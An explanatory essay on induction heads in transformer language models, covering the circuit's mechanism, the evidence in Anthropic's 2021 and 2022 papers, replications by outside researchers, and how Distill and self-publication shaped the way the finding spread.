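# How Distill, self-published papers, open software and courses spread the induction-heads finding

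## What is an induction head, and what makes a result foundational?

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "7 K" appears and "7" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "K" next. The name refers to inductive reasoning, in this case the inference that if B followed A before, B will probably follow A again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term in a paper posted on the company's own website in December 2021. In a longer paper, posted there in March 2022, they argued that induction heads might account for most of the benefit that language models get from earlier text.

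Induction heads have since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained neural networks. Newcomers often find an induction head as their first exercise, and writers call the finding foundational. How well the evidence supports that description depends on what they mean by it and which version of the finding they are describing.

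### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

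Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because later layers can use the information that earlier layers add. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The 2021 paper left out MLPs and dealt with "attention-only" models of at most two layers. Elhage and colleagues named their lack of progress on MLPs as a major weakness.

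Much of the 2021 paper rests on the observation that an attention head does two things that can be studied separately. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") does the matching by computing a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key at each available position. The head attends most to the position whose key best fits the query. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") then handles the copying, determining what the head takes from the position it attends to and what it adds to the residual stream at the current one.

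### A worked example

After the text 7 K 2 9 7, where each character is a token, a model with a working induction head should favour K as the next token. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. They form a circuit, a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and writes a record of it into the residual stream, whether or not a later layer uses that record. At K, for example, it in effect writes "preceded by 7".

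| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Does the record match the current 7? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | none | no |
| 2 | K | preceded by 7 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | preceded by K | no |
| 4 | 9 | preceded by 2 | no |
| 5 (current) | 7 | preceded by 9 | no |

The second-layer head is the induction head itself. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, 7. Its keys encode the records in the third column, so the best match is at position 2, and the head attends there. Its OV circuit then reads the token there, K, and adds a vector that raises K's score as the next token. If K does come next, the same steps repeat one position later. The current K matches "preceded by K" at position 3, and the token 2 becomes more likely. An induction head can reproduce a long passage this way. Elhage and colleagues found that when nothing matches, the head attends to a special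 token at the start of the text and does nothing.

People sometimes mix up which head does what. Demidov and Goswami (2024) write in *Induction*, a university course page, that the previous-token head searches for an earlier occurrence. In the 2021 account, that head attends only one step back, and all the matching happens in the second layer.

A little algebra shows why the arrangement works. Let c be the vector for the current token, s the vector for the token at some earlier position, and b the vector for the token just before that one. The previous-token head adds a transformed copy of b, written Mb, so the residual stream at the earlier position holds roughly s + Mb. If W is the matrix of the induction head's QK circuit, the attention score for that position is

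score = c·Ws + c·WMb

The term c·Ws compares the current token with the token at the earlier position, which doesn't help here. The term c·WMb compares the current token with the token just before that position. If WM gives identical tokens a high score, the head attends to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's keys.

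### The evidence for the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a small two-layer model. A single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads. To test whether those were induction heads, they gave the model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row, so that knowing which English words usually go together would not help. The suspected heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence.

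Elhage and colleagues also examined the weights. Both matching and copying need a matrix that raises each token's score for itself, and such a matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both their QK and their OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues worried that this evidence was circular, because they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered that strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, which seems right. They conceded that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying in every sense of the word.

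Elhage and colleagues also ran a check using ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model can no longer do. They ablated the paths in which one head passes on what another head has already moved. The loss barely changed, so they set those paths aside.

After publication they discovered a bug in their software. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head was as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even in this toy model, the circuit involved slightly more than a previous-token head and an induction head.

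The LessWrong post *how do induction heads actually work in transformers* raises a different objection. Induction is supposed to work for any A and B, yet a head has too little room to copy a token's identity without heavy compression. Heads in the 2021 models typically had 64 dimensions, while the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so a record such as "preceded by 7" must be rough. It can still single out the right position among a few hundred, so the objection is more about how exact the copying is than about whether the circuit exists.

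Induction heads in larger models vary a good deal around the basic pattern. Saanum (2025) studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, handles a token that has already had several different successors. Some induction heads favored the latest successor and some the earliest, while for others the choice depended on what had come before the token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads across all the layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Heads in the early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. One middle-layer head matched by sound, attending in a poem from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Only its QK circuit was loose, and its OV circuit copied the line break just as a literal induction head's would.

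### Why one layer is not enough

Before the first layer runs, the residual stream at K contains information about K but not its neighbours. An attention score depends on the two positions being compared, so a first-layer head at the final 7 can compare 7 with K but has no access to the fact that a 7 came before K. An induction head needs an earlier layer to supply that information. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. Most heads in those models copied tokens, but only to places where ordinary word statistics made the copied token plausible.

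The restriction applies to standard transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) got around it by blending each position's key with the previous position's key, which gives a single layer the information it otherwise lacks.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, measure a transformer's size as h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m is the dimension of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision. They prove that this product must grow at least in proportion to n for a one-layer transformer to solve the task on every input of length n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with fixed h and m, and with p growing only as the logarithm of n.

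Their proof turns the task into a communication problem. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants one of them. Bob can't send Alice anything, so Alice must send at least k bits to be sure of giving him the right one. The proof puts Alice's bits into a sequence with a marker from Bob before each one. The marker is a question mark before the bit Bob wants and 0 before every other bit, and the sequence ends with a second question mark. The correct continuation is whatever followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. Each head in a one-layer transformer computes a weighted average over positions, and Alice can summarise her share of that average in about m × p bits. With h heads, Alice could give Bob the answer in roughly h × m × p bits, so that product cannot be much smaller than k.

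The theorem describes how the required model size grows with input length, so it does not by itself explain why Anthropic's one-layer models had no induction heads. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits of precision give a product of about 12,000, while those models took in at most 2,048 tokens. At that size, the simpler argument about attention scores and the observation that training did not produce the heads are stronger evidence.

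### A second route, through positions

Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In the worked example, the first head would act at the final 7, attend to the earlier 7, and copy its position, 1, into the current residual stream. The induction head would then shift that position forward by one and attend to position 2, where K stands. They call this method pointer arithmetic. The first head's output feeds the induction head's query (Q-composition). The method only works in a model that stores positions in the residual stream, which GPT-2 does but the models Anthropic studied did not. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) takes up this version and recasts a psychological model of human recall as a position-based induction head.

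It is unclear how much GPT-2 relies on the position-based method. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small, the smallest version, predicts "Mary" as the last word of a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives a drink. Two previous-token heads fed the keys of the induction heads involved. A search for heads that fed the induction heads' queries found no significant effect. These results cover only one model and one type of sentence, so the position-based method may still matter elsewhere.

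With more than one mechanism in play, and with no good way to read the weights of large models that contain MLPs, Olsson and colleagues changed the definition. In their paper an induction head is any head that behaves like one on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token after the earlier match, and it makes that token more likely. (The induction score, which measures the share of a head's attention that falls in the right place, follows from this definition.)

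A post on the Alignment Forum, *some common confusion about induction heads*, warns that readers switch between the two definitions. They explain the circuit from the toy model, then cite its importance in large models, where researchers have identified the heads by behaviour alone. The post adds that a test on random tokens reveals little about a head's role in ordinary text, because some heads may compute something more complicated on real sentences and perform induction only when random input contains no other usable pattern.

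### Two measures and two claims

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict better, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two different ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in its prompt. For instance, the prompt might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word to translate. The token-loss difference, which requires no task, is the gap in loss between an early and a late position in the text, the 50th and 500th tokens in the 2022 study. It measures how much easier later tokens are to predict because the model has more text to use.

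Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it does not depend on which tasks someone selects. They acknowledged the drawback that it does not isolate any particular behaviour, and Demidov and Goswami also note that it is hard to interpret for concrete tasks. In one of the 2022 results, for example, the difference was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) once a model was past an early stage of training, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly one and a half times the probability. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts. A component that explains the token-loss difference need not explain few-shot accuracy.

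The narrower of the finding's two claims is that induction heads exist, continue repeated sequences, and recur across transformers with two or more layers. Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers, said on the AXRP podcast in 2023 that the circuit occurred in every transformer the team had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters.

The broad claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large language models. Olsson and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis, and rated their own evidence for it in large models as medium and correlational. The weaker claim that induction heads contribute something is hard to deny, because a head that copies earlier continuations must help whenever a text repeats itself. For the broad claim to be true, the heads that copy random tokens must also match things that are merely similar, and this looser matching must outweigh all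 the model's other ways of using context. The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a good example of looser matching, but it doesn't show what share of in-context learning such heads supply.

The broad claim could hold for the token-loss difference but fail for few-shot accuracy. Later researchers have proposed that few-shot accuracy is explained by a different kind of head, the function-vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task in the prompt.

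### Three senses of "foundational"

A result may be foundational because it has strong support, so others can safely build on it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats induction heads this way when it calls their emergence an "important and reproducible finding". It describes them as heads that copy from input to output, so the praise applies to the narrow claim that heads of this kind emerge.

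"Foundational" may instead mean that a result led to later research. Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, added a summary of follow-up work to the paper in February 2023. By then, several researchers had reproduced the general results. One group had used stricter tests to describe the heads more exactly, and another had shown that repeating a similar mechanism could fit a linear model to examples in the prompt. Nanda said on AXRP that he suspected induction heads had also inspired a new model architecture. Leading to later research is a merit, but it does not show that a result is correct, since a mistaken hypothesis can also prompt years of work.

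Finally, a result may be foundational because people teach and cite it widely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents induction heads under the heading "The Prototypical Circuit". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses them as a case study in three chapters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites the 2021 paper as "foundational work" and credits it with both the circuit and the mathematical description of attention. Such a citation can be fully deserved without bearing on whether the broad claim is true.

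Teaching can produce some evidence. A student who runs repeated random tokens through a model and finds a head that attends to the right place has reproduced part of the narrow claim. The exercise doesn't test the broad claim, no matter how many students do it.

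## How did circuits research come to be published outside journals?

Anthropic posted both induction-heads papers on its own website, without journal review. Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, had co-founded the journal Distill in 2017 and helped write the 2021 statement suspending it. Many of the website's practices, including interactive figures and invited comments from outsiders, come from Distill, as does the argument for publishing without referees.

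### What a Distill article added to a PDF

Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, were *Distill*'s founding editors. Nielsen (2017) announced the launch in *Distill* in March 2017, complaining that most academic journals had barely adapted to the web and that PDFs were "not an exciting form". A *Distill* article could include a working model, so readers could change a setting to test a guess and see the result at once, whereas a PDF can show only what a model did at the settings its authors chose. Nielsen, who sat on the journal's steering committee, hoped that people would eventually do research inside such articles.

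The founders also wanted authors to get academic credit for this kind of work. They gave Distill the standard features of an academic journal, including registration with CrossRef, which keeps records of academic publications. That way its articles would appear in Google Scholar.

In an update on the journal's first year, Distill (2018) singled out Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article on a standard method for speeding up optimization. Specialists think about the method in terms of the problem's eigenvalues, and they usually share this intuition at a whiteboard rather than in print. Goh built it into an interactive diagram. Building the diagram also exposed a gap in Goh's understanding, because momentum turned out to flatten the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways.

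The editors described a path from reading to interactive diagrams, then to notebooks that run in the browser, and finally to new experiments. A notebook is a document that mixes text with code the reader can run and edit. Normally, someone who wants to test a paper's result must install software and get the model running before doing anything new. Several Distill articles instead linked their diagrams to notebooks that reproduced them, so a reader could rerun a result, change something, and sometimes start a new experiment within minutes. The editors called this "active reproducibility", meaning that the work was convenient to repeat and not just possible to repeat.

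By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, which had drawn more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. The papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors estimated that this put Distill in the top 2% of journals, though they admitted that a high average is easier to reach with so few papers. About 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, or roughly 3% of those who viewed the articles containing them. The editors didn't report how many ran experiments, but 6,000 is probably far more people than open the code for most machine learning papers.

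Distill also reviewed papers publicly. Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing and revising code, and referees posted their comments there. Readers could follow the exchange between referees and authors, and some sent corrections after publication.

### The Circuits thread

In the 2018 update, the editors suspected that their high standards led authors to hold back early results, but they had no remedy yet. By 2020, Distill was trying out a format called the thread, partly to address this problem. A thread collected short articles, experiments and critical comments on one narrow topic, and anyone could join the discussion in a group chat. The editors thought the format might be great or terrible, and planned to try it twice before deciding.

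The Circuits thread studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to try to study them one by one. Distill proposed that the natural unit of publication for such work was a short paper on a single circuit or a small family of features (things in the image, such as curves, that neurons respond to). Such a topic was small and unusual for a machine learning paper.

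The first article argued that networks contain meaningful features, that meaningful circuits connect them, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Eight more articles followed, on topics such as neurons that detect curves and neurons that respond where fine detail borders coarse detail. For one of them, the researchers worked out an algorithm from a network's weights and then built a new network from scratch to carry it out. This was a demanding check, because a network based on a serious misreading of the weights probably would not have worked.

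The rules for accepting articles were looser than a journal's. Anyone could suggest an article in the chat channel, and the authors already in the thread decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor decided only if those authors disagreed. Experts in neighbouring fields could contribute criticism, and newcomers could ask for a small project. The editors asked readers to treat all of it as "early stage exploratory research". So Distill was letting authors do much of the selection well before it stopped publishing.

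Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, date the thread from March 2020 to April 2021 and trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to it. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision and which other researchers had begun to doubt. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the thread as "a series of blogposts by OpenAI researchers", although it appeared in a registered journal with its own citation details. If interpretability specialists regarded the thread as blog posts, the journal's formal status had done little for its authors.

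### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a hiatus of one year that might become indefinite, in a statement Olah drafted with three others. The founders had expected a journal to make institutions take interactive articles and explanations seriously, but after four years they no longer believed it would. They wrote that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones remained unmoved. Interactive articles took enormous effort, and few people could do both the science and the design. These difficulties, rather than the lack of a venue, kept authors from writing them.

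Much of that effort fell on the editors, who were volunteers with full-time research jobs. In 2018 they estimated that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. According to the 2021 statement, they spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article. They later cut back, but every submission still needed a great deal of help, which often came too late to change an article's foundations. Several volunteers burned out.

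Mentoring authors also made it harder for editors to judge their articles. An editor might spend weeks improving an article and championing its author, and then have to accept or reject it. Sometimes the editor contributed so much that the author offered co-authorship, which would have been fair but would have given the editor a stake in the decision. Handing the decision to a colleague solved only part of the problem, because critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors.

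Some critics saw Distill as a vehicle for promoting the people who ran it. The editors replied that very few people wrote interactive articles, that each one took immense effort, and that for every critic there were probably many satisfied readers. This is a good defence of the articles, but the complaint was about who decided what to publish. Distill had used independent acting editors to handle conflicts of interest since at least 2018, and it still turned away several articles by its own editors that the team thought readers would value. The editors concluded that a structure that made useful work look corrupt was probably a bad one.

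Meanwhile, Distill's review process had become slow and much like any other journal's. The editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided to preserve it as it was.

### The case for self-publication, and what it leaves out

The statement also argues that most authors would do better to self-publish. Researchers in many areas of physics and much of machine learning already did so through arXiv, a public server where they post papers without waiting for a journal. Self-published work can appear quickly, in any format, and on topics that fit no existing journal.

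The editors granted that journal review can stop misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce, and that it saves readers time by filtering out weak papers. It also gives feedback to junior researchers who may have no other source of it. It can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism, and double-blind review may make the process fairer.

Distill's editors questioned whether journals were the best way to get these benefits, given the drawbacks. They thought that for every paper where misinformation could harm the public, such as one about COVID, thousands interested only a handful of specialists, the same people journals ask to review. They also doubted that peer review catches many errors. Distill had experimented with discussion articles, in which researchers publicly debated a contested paper. The editors found that reviewers put orders of magnitude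 more effort into these because the paper mattered and their comments counted as a contribution. The editors favored concentrating review on important and controversial work.

For everything else, they pointed to informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing. Authors have a strong incentive to organize this quickly, and their colleagues want to help someone they know.

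This argument is persuasive on speed and effort but weaker on independence, because a colleague who wants to help can give good advice but won't necessarily judge well whether outsiders should believe the result. Informal review also works best for people with well-placed colleagues, so it is least useful to the junior researchers the editors had in mind. Only the discussion articles came close to replacing formal review as a way to get separate groups to answer each other's criticism, and they took so much work that few papers could ever have one.

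The editors also noticed that an article on one organization's blog tends to look like that organization's property, whereas Distill had given authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish together. They suggested giving each article its own website, as the researcher David Ha and collaborators had done using Distill's free template.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Several contributors to the Circuits thread had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which posted the first induction-heads paper on a site called the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, five months after Distill's hiatus began. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed on 8 March 2022 and reached arXiv that September. The arXiv posting made the paper easier to find and cite but did not add peer review, because arXiv's moderators do not referee submissions.

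The new site kept many of Distill's features. Olsson and colleagues included interactive visualizations, a statement of who had done what, a log of changes made after publication, and a ready-made citation that lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. But the original thread had been open to anyone who joined its chat channel, while the 2022 paper's 26 authors all worked at Anthropic. By publishing on its own site, the company gave up a neutral venue but avoided the charge of partiality that Distill's editors had faced, since readers don't expect a company's research site to be impartial about whose work it publishes.

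Publishing outside journals also left Olsson and colleagues free to present an unfinished argument. They called their evidence for the broad claim "preliminary and indirect" and said they wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence even when it was inconclusive. Referees might well have asked them to drop the broad claim or do more experiments first. Instead, readers got the hypothesis early, with the authors' ratings of how well each part was supported. This works well as long as people who repeat the claim also report the ratings.

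### Two replications in place of referees

Olsson and colleagues invited several outside researchers who were also studying induction heads to comment on the paper, an idea they credited to the original Circuits thread and Distill's discussion articles. Two comments appeared with the paper, and both reported replications.

Adam Scherlis wrote for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had taken up this kind of work partly because of Anthropic's example. Redwood's researchers reliably found the same two-head circuit in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with just one head of each kind. They then tested how well the simple description of each head matched what it did. They replaced a head's actual attention pattern with an idealized one that followed the description exactly, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating the head:

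share recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the idealized pattern) / (rise in loss with the head ablated)

Suppose, to take made-up figures, that ablating a head raises the loss by 0.20 and the idealized pattern raises it by only 0.07. The description then recovers 65% of what the head contributes. Scherlis reported these results:

| Head | Idealized attention pattern | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
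| Previous-token head | Always the token just before | 99% |
| Induction head | The first token of the text, plus the token after each exact match of the current token | about 65% |
| Induction head | The same, plus the token after each match of the last two tokens | about 75% |

Measured by the loss, the previous-token head does almost exactly what its name suggests. The standard description of the induction head accounts for only about two-thirds of its contribution, and matching on two tokens instead of one adds another tenth. About a quarter remains unexplained. Since the substitution changed only the attention pattern, the head must sometimes attend usefully to places that neither rule picks out, or weight the matches in a way that the idealized pattern misses.

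Redwood's work also supported the 2021 account of how the two heads communicate. The previous-token head's OV circuit copied each token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit converted it back into the usual encoding for comparison. The induction head's OV circuit mostly copied tokens exactly, but it also loosely matched some tokens with similar meanings.

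Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the 2022 paper's behavioural definition to two models that other organizations had trained and released, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo, provided the computing power. Both models had likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Two clear cases were head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and head 0 in layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Lieberum gave both models a long Harry Potter passage in which the first paragraph appeared twice. In the second copy, virtually every token attended to the token that had followed it in the first. Lieberum put the results online in an interactive form, so readers could check any head in any layer.

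The Harry Potter passage is a weaker test than random tokens. But grammar or meaning alone would be unlikely to produce a match at nearly every token, and Lieberum claimed only to have found "potential" induction heads.

Lieberum also disagreed with the authors on a side issue, their speculation about how long a model's input must be for induction heads to form. Lieberum had seen a model learn induction easily from artificial sequences with a context of only four tokens, and argued that the required length depended on the data rather than the model. Although the comment was invited, Lieberum ended it by doubting that this line of research would do much for interpretability.

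### What this kind of review can catch

The two replications supported the narrow claim well. People outside Anthropic found the heads in models Anthropic had not trained, and Redwood's substitution test went beyond looking at attention patterns. Replications like these can expose errors that a referee who only reads the manuscript would almost certainly miss, like the bug Anthropic discovered in its software after the 2021 paper came out.

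Neither replication in the published comments tested the paper's broad claim, which most needed outside scrutiny. Redwood studied small models without MLPs, where the case for induction heads was already strongest. Lieberum found induction heads in larger models but did not ablate them or measure how much they contributed to in-context learning.

The authors chose who would comment on the paper, and they asked people already studying induction heads. They had corresponded in detail with Lieberum, among others, while writing it. Researchers like these are well placed to check whether the heads exist, but less likely to ask whether something else explains in-context learning. Commenters also couldn't require another experiment or a narrower claim, as a journal's editor can. The Distill editors questioned how many errors peer review catches, so journal referees might have missed the same problems,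 but at least some of them would probably have come from outside this small circle.

### How the thread publishes in 2026

Anthropic still publishes work at different stages of completion on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The full-length papers have kept their form. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also appeared on arXiv. Smaller results go into occasional bulletins. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a short note on a way of summarizing a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation lists three authors and an editor. The team asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". Distill's editors made a similar request in 2020.

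In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models hold a small set of concepts that they can report and reason with, separate from a much larger volume of automatic processing. They compared this to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. They released code, their prompts and an online demonstration on open models with the paper, which helps readers start experimenting sooner, much as Distill's notebooks did.

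Anthropic published three responses to the paper, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the paper's authors while it was still changing. They objected that it had not shown "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Further analyses followed, as a good referee would hope, and the two noted in their commentary where the new results bore on their objections.

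Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, received an advance draft and tried to replicate the results with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The core claims held up. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and a simpler explanation could account for the result of a test of multi-step recall. Nanda thought the outright failures might come from experimenter error or from the weaker model. Neither of the 2022 comments had reported a failed test, so readers learned more from this one about the finding's possible limits. Nanda also noted that a coding agent, given the paper, did most of the replication fairly well. If replication becomes that easy, it will be a more practical substitute for peer review than it was in 2022.

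Anthropic still picks the commentators, however. Nanda was an author of both induction-heads papers, and so was hardly a stranger to the thread.

### Two communities that rarely read each other

Recognizing that somebody did similar work years earlier takes a reader who knows the older literature, because a replication can't show it. In this case, that literature came largely from another community. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, had been analyzing the insides of language models since at least 2016. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these researchers had studied individual neurons, mapped the behaviour of attention heads, and trained small classifiers called probes to find out what information a model's layers contained. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 their subject had its own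 track at the field's main conference.

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where saliency methods dominated and circuit analysis was new. But when it moved to language models in 2021, its goals and methods largely continued what NLP researchers were already doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat induction heads as a partial exception. They write that earlier work had described single heads with predictable behaviour, while the induction-heads research explained how pairs of heads work together.

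NLP researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community had little contact at first, partly because of where they published. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI risk argued against publishing it because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the new community existed, and its members may have taken NLP researchers' silence as a lack of interest.

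When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers hadn't read their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with "a large body of work" from roughly the previous five years. Others said that the newcomers kept reinventing old tools. One example is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations with those from another input to see which ones change the answer. A popular guide by Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. A referee from NLP would quite likely have noticed the earlier work, but someone rerunning the experiments would have had no reason to look for it.

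Belinkov's complaint was about a different paper, on controlling models through their internal representations, and it fits the induction-heads paper less well. Olsson and colleagues discussed earlier work on attention heads, acknowledged that previous-token heads were already widely known, and pointed out older reports of induction-like attention patterns in translation. They had also corresponded with NLP academics, including Sam Bowman, who had co-written an early paper on probing.

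Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side, and much of their evidence for the complaint comes from social media posts. But they discussed their history of the field with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also describe the two groups drawing closer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now submit to general machine learning conferences, and many NLP researchers have adopted the label for their own work, partly because it attracts students and grants. In 2024 the newcomers still mostly stayed away from specialist NLP venues such as the BlackboxNLP workshop, where Saphra and Wiegreffe published their history.

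They also point out that popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who learns from one of these guides meets induction heads early, in part because the guide leaves out the preceding years.

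## What did the 2022 study show, and how strong was its evidence?

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning in models of every size, including models with MLPs, which they could not reverse-engineer. They observed models during training, altered the architecture of some, and removed heads from others. They compared this approach to how neuroscientists learn about part of the brain by studying its development and patients with injuries. They used the results to make six arguments that induction heads explain in-context learning across model sizes, and rated the strength of each.

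### The models and the measurements

The study covers 34 transformers, with copies called snapshots saved at intervals during training. Twelve of the main models were small, with one to six layers; six had only attention heads, and six also had MLPs. Each trained on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and code, and Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each. Another six, which Anthropic also used for other projects, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. These "full-scale" models had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, at intervals that doubled each time. The remaining models were small models trained only on books, to see whether the data mattered, and models with a modified attention mechanism, each paired with an unmodified control.

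Olsson and colleagues ran every snapshot of the model on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and calculated the token-loss difference. They also gave every head two tests on random tokens. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of the head's attention fell on tokens that had followed the current token earlier. For the copying score, which runs from −1 to 1, they measured whether the head raised the probability of the token it attended to. A head had to pass both tests to count as an induction head. A few heads in the larger models passed the first test but got negative scores on the second, meaning they attended to the right token but made it less likely. The researchers listed these heads among the things they could not explain.

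In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed directly from the weights, so it is reasonable to identify heads in those models by behaviour alone. The same check was not possible in the large models.

The study also includes more than 50,000 head ablations. The twelve main small models have only 504 heads between them, so most of the total comes from repeating the ablations at many snapshots.

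### The phase change

The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose quickly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during that rise. The one-layer models never developed induction heads or gained much in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It is visible even in the model's overall loss, which usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. During the phase change, the fall briefly speeds up again, leaving a small bump in the curve. They found no other bump like it. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill like arithmetic would barely change it, and whatever happens during the phase change must affect many predictions.

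They also checked whether the models' predictions changed in kind. For each snapshot, they recorded the loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts, then used principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few, to plot the snapshots in two dimensions. Each model's snapshots trace its path through training. The paths of models with two or more layers turned sharply during the phase change, but the one-layer model's path did not.

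After the phase change, the model was much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. The mistake is better evidence than the success, because many kinds of improvement would help with a repeated name, but a head that copies earlier continuations should also make this particular error. Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage only as an illustration.

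The paper's main text puts the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but its technical details put it at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models. The discrepancy affects one of the paper's checks, on whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused the phase change. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, ramped up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This ramp overlaps with the earlier window but ends before the later one. The schedule is still an unlikely cause, since the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

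Olsson and colleagues rate this argument "Medium, Correlational" for models of every size. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the phase change, but they give three reasons not to credit that whole share to induction heads.

One alternative explanation is that something else forms at the same time as induction heads and causes most of the jump in in-context learning. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to pass information between heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

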